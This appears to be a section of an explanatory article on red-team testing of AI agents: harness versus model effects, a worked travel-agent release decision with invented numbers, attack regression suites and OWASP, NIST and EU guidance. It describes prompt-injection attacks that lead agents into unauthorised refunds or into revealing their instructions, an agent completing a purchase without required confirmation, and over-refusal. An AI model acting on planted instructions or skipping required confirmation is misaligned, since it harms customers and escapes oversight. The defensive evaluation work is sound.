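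The range of results in *HarnessRisk* reflects differences between models as well as harnesses. *ActBench* separated the two by keeping DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model and replacing the whole harness. The choice of harness changed how exposed the agent was to attacks involving memory and passwords, but every harness was still vulnerable in at least 73.7% of malicious runs. Changing the model made a bigger difference than changing the harness. A company with a weak model should not expect a new harness to make it safe, but it does need to retest after switching harnesses.

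A harness built for security can also change quality in unexpected ways. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to reorder a shirt. Without the harness, the agent put the shirt in the basket and stopped to ask for confirmation. With it, the agent completed the purchase. The paper counts this as a gain because the user had already authorised the purchase. Under Foundry's default rules, which require a person to confirm financial transactions, the same purchase could count as a violation. The company has to decide which behaviour it wants before it can score that behaviour in either test.

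The attacker's software also affects the results. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026), the security company Lasso built an attacking agent and changed its harness while keeping the model, instructions, tools and targets the same. The change altered the attacker's strategy and whether network defences blocked it. Underhill (2026), in *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results*, reports Lasso's conclusion that the harness can influence red-teaming performance as much as the model does. This doesn't contradict *ActBench*, which varied the target rather than the attacker. A team that compares this month's success rate with last month's should check that neither the attacker's software nor the target's has changed in between.

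### Choosing between two versions

Suppose the travel company now uses version A of its agent and is considering version B, which has a newer model and can read emails from hotels. The company sorts attack goals by severity. Severe goals are stealing money or personal data, moderate ones are making booking changes that staff can reverse, and minor ones are getting the agent to reveal its instructions. It tries each attack scenario ten times and reports success rates as ASR@10. People have checked all the reported successes and a sample of the failures.

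For coverage, the company lists each combination of a place where an attacker can put text and a harm the attacker might cause. It set the requirements in the second column before testing.

| Measure | Required | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, of 500 | At least 85% | 88% | 92% |
| Legitimate but suspicious-looking requests refused, of 200 | At most 5% | 3% | 4% |
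| Severe scenarios broken, of 300 | 95% upper bound at most 2% | 0 (bound 1.0%) | 6 (bound 3.9%) |
| Moderate scenarios broken, of 300 | At most 10% | 24 (8%) | 9 (3%) |
| Minor scenarios broken, of 300 | Report only | 60 (20%) | 24 (8%) |
| Combinations tested | All | 24 of 24 | 24 of 30 |

The company should not release B in its current form, because B fails the requirement for severe attacks and the six combinations that come with the new email tool haven't been tested yet. Any average of task completion and overall ASR would still favour B, which completes more tasks than A and has an ASR of 4.3%, compared with 9.3% for A.

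Severity weighting gives a less definite answer. Suppose a severe success costs $2,000, a moderate one $100 and a minor one $5, and that each month 100 attackers pursue moderate goals and 100 pursue minor ones. Excluding severe attacks, the expected monthly loss is $900 for A and $340 for B. Each attacker with a severe goal adds $40 to B's expected loss and nothing to A's, if A's true rate is the measured zero. A is then cheaper if there are more than 14 such attackers a month. If A's true rate is at its upper bound of 1%, the break-even point rises to 28. A company that doesn't know whether it faces five such attackers or fifty can't use severity weighting to choose between the versions, but it can still apply its thresholds.

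All six severe successes led to unauthorised refunds. The company first tries a stronger warning in the agent's instructions, then removes the warning and puts the $100 limit into the payment software. It tests the missing combinations and repeats both kinds of test on each repaired build, with newly generated attacks.

| Measure | B with a warning | B with a limit in the payment software |
|---|---|---|
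| Ordinary tasks completed | 87% | 92% |
| Legitimate but suspicious-looking requests refused | 9% | 4% |
| Severe scenarios broken, of 300 | 1 (bound 1.6%) | 0 (bound 1.0%) |
| Moderate scenarios broken, of 300 | 7 (2.3%) | 9 (3%) |
| Combinations tested | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

With the warning, the agent is safe enough by the company's standard but refuses too many legitimate requests. The company would have approved this build if it had considered only the red-team report. The build with the software limit meets every requirement, so the company can release it. It could start with a small share of customers, because a bound of 1.0% still allows an occasional successful attack with severe consequences.

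These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to justify its thresholds. It should also avoid drawing strong conclusions from categories with few cases. *SkillSafetyBench* has 155 cases in 30 categories, about five per category. Across three runs, only 16 of the categories had the same number of successful attacks each time. The paper therefore reports exact counts with their denominators and treats differences between categories as clues rather than as a ranking.

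### How discovered attacks become regression tests

Strands Agents advises developers to fix each weakness, run the same attack again and keep it in a regression suite, a set of tests for old failures that is rerun after every change. For the travel company, each of the six refund attacks becomes a saved scenario with the planted text, the starting state of the bookings and a check on the refund table. The check should look for any refund above the limit and ignore the agent's wording, because the wording will change with the next model.

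Replaying an attack once isn't enough to show that it has been fixed. An attack that originally worked in 20% of attempts would fail in a single replay 80% of the time even if the company had fixed nothing. With fourteen replays, the chance that an unfixed attack fails every time drops below 5%.

Regression suites also become outdated. Developers repair their agents against the saved attacks, and may train on them, so the pass rate rises faster than resistance to new attacks does. Tools change too, and an attack written for last year's refund form may no longer have a target. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each had an ASR of 1% or less on AgentDojo, an older test. On the paper's own test, which targets general-purpose computer agents, average ASRs exceeded 60% on two harnesses. The tasks, attacks and harnesses differed, so the gap isn't due only to AgentDojo's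 age, but a company that relied on AgentDojo would have had no warning of the higher rates.

The company therefore also needs new attacks for each release decision, and it should withhold some of them from the developers, as AgentHarm does with some of its tasks.

Staff can add new cases from production monitoring to both suites. If they find a hotel review that contains instructions for the agent, they can add it to the attack suite, even if the agent ignored it. If the agent refuses to help a customer follow an airline's rebooking email, that conversation belongs in the over-refusal tests. If the agent changes a booking wrongly without any attack, that case belongs in the quality suite. The company would need to remove personal details before saving these cases.

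Microsoft's scheduled scans use synthetic attacks, so a company has to add real ones itself. Monitoring also gives the company its best estimate of how often attacks happen, which it needs for severity weighting. The estimate will be too low, because the most successful attacks may go unnoticed.

### What official guidance says

Current guidance covers how to run each kind of test in much more detail than how to combine the results. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, sets out eight phases from planning to remediation. Its summary emphasizes reproducible findings, measurable outcomes and cooperation with the people who defend the system.

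NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the draft in July. The draft's metrics included attack success rate, recall, false-positive rate and pass@k, so they covered the accuracy of the scoring. The draft also paired each confirmed attack with a way to detect it, and used successful attacks in both regression tests and monitoring rules. Neither OWASP's summary nor NeuralTrust's account mentions a rule for weighing these results against ordinary quality.

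NIST covers parts of the problem in separate documents. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced NIST's draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. The draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST says these benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and it expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation later. In November it published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), which is open for comment until December 18. This draft classifies attacks and defences and, according to NIST (2026), focuses on agents. It could help a company define its test coverage, but a classification of attacks doesn't set an acceptable success rate for them.

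NIST came closer to joining different kinds of result in a pilot study. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) combined annotated conversations and testers' questionnaires in "measurement trees". Each tree places a summary score above the measurements that produced it, so a reader can trace a poor result back to its source. This answers part of the objection to single scores, but someone still has to choose the weights. NIST also presents the trees as a way to explore and summarise data, which is a more modest purpose than approving a release.

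Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (July 2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, explicitly excludes red teaming, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so it does not address how to combine the two sets of results. It refers readers to other documents for the special problems of testing agents.

The EU's AI Act supports the use of thresholds, at least for the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, and Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act doesn't set the thresholds or say how much accuracy a provider may trade for security. Technical standards are meant to add detail, and OWASP's *AI Exchange* says its own guidance has shaped the draft security standard. An ordinary travel-booking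 agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the company would have to choose its own thresholds.
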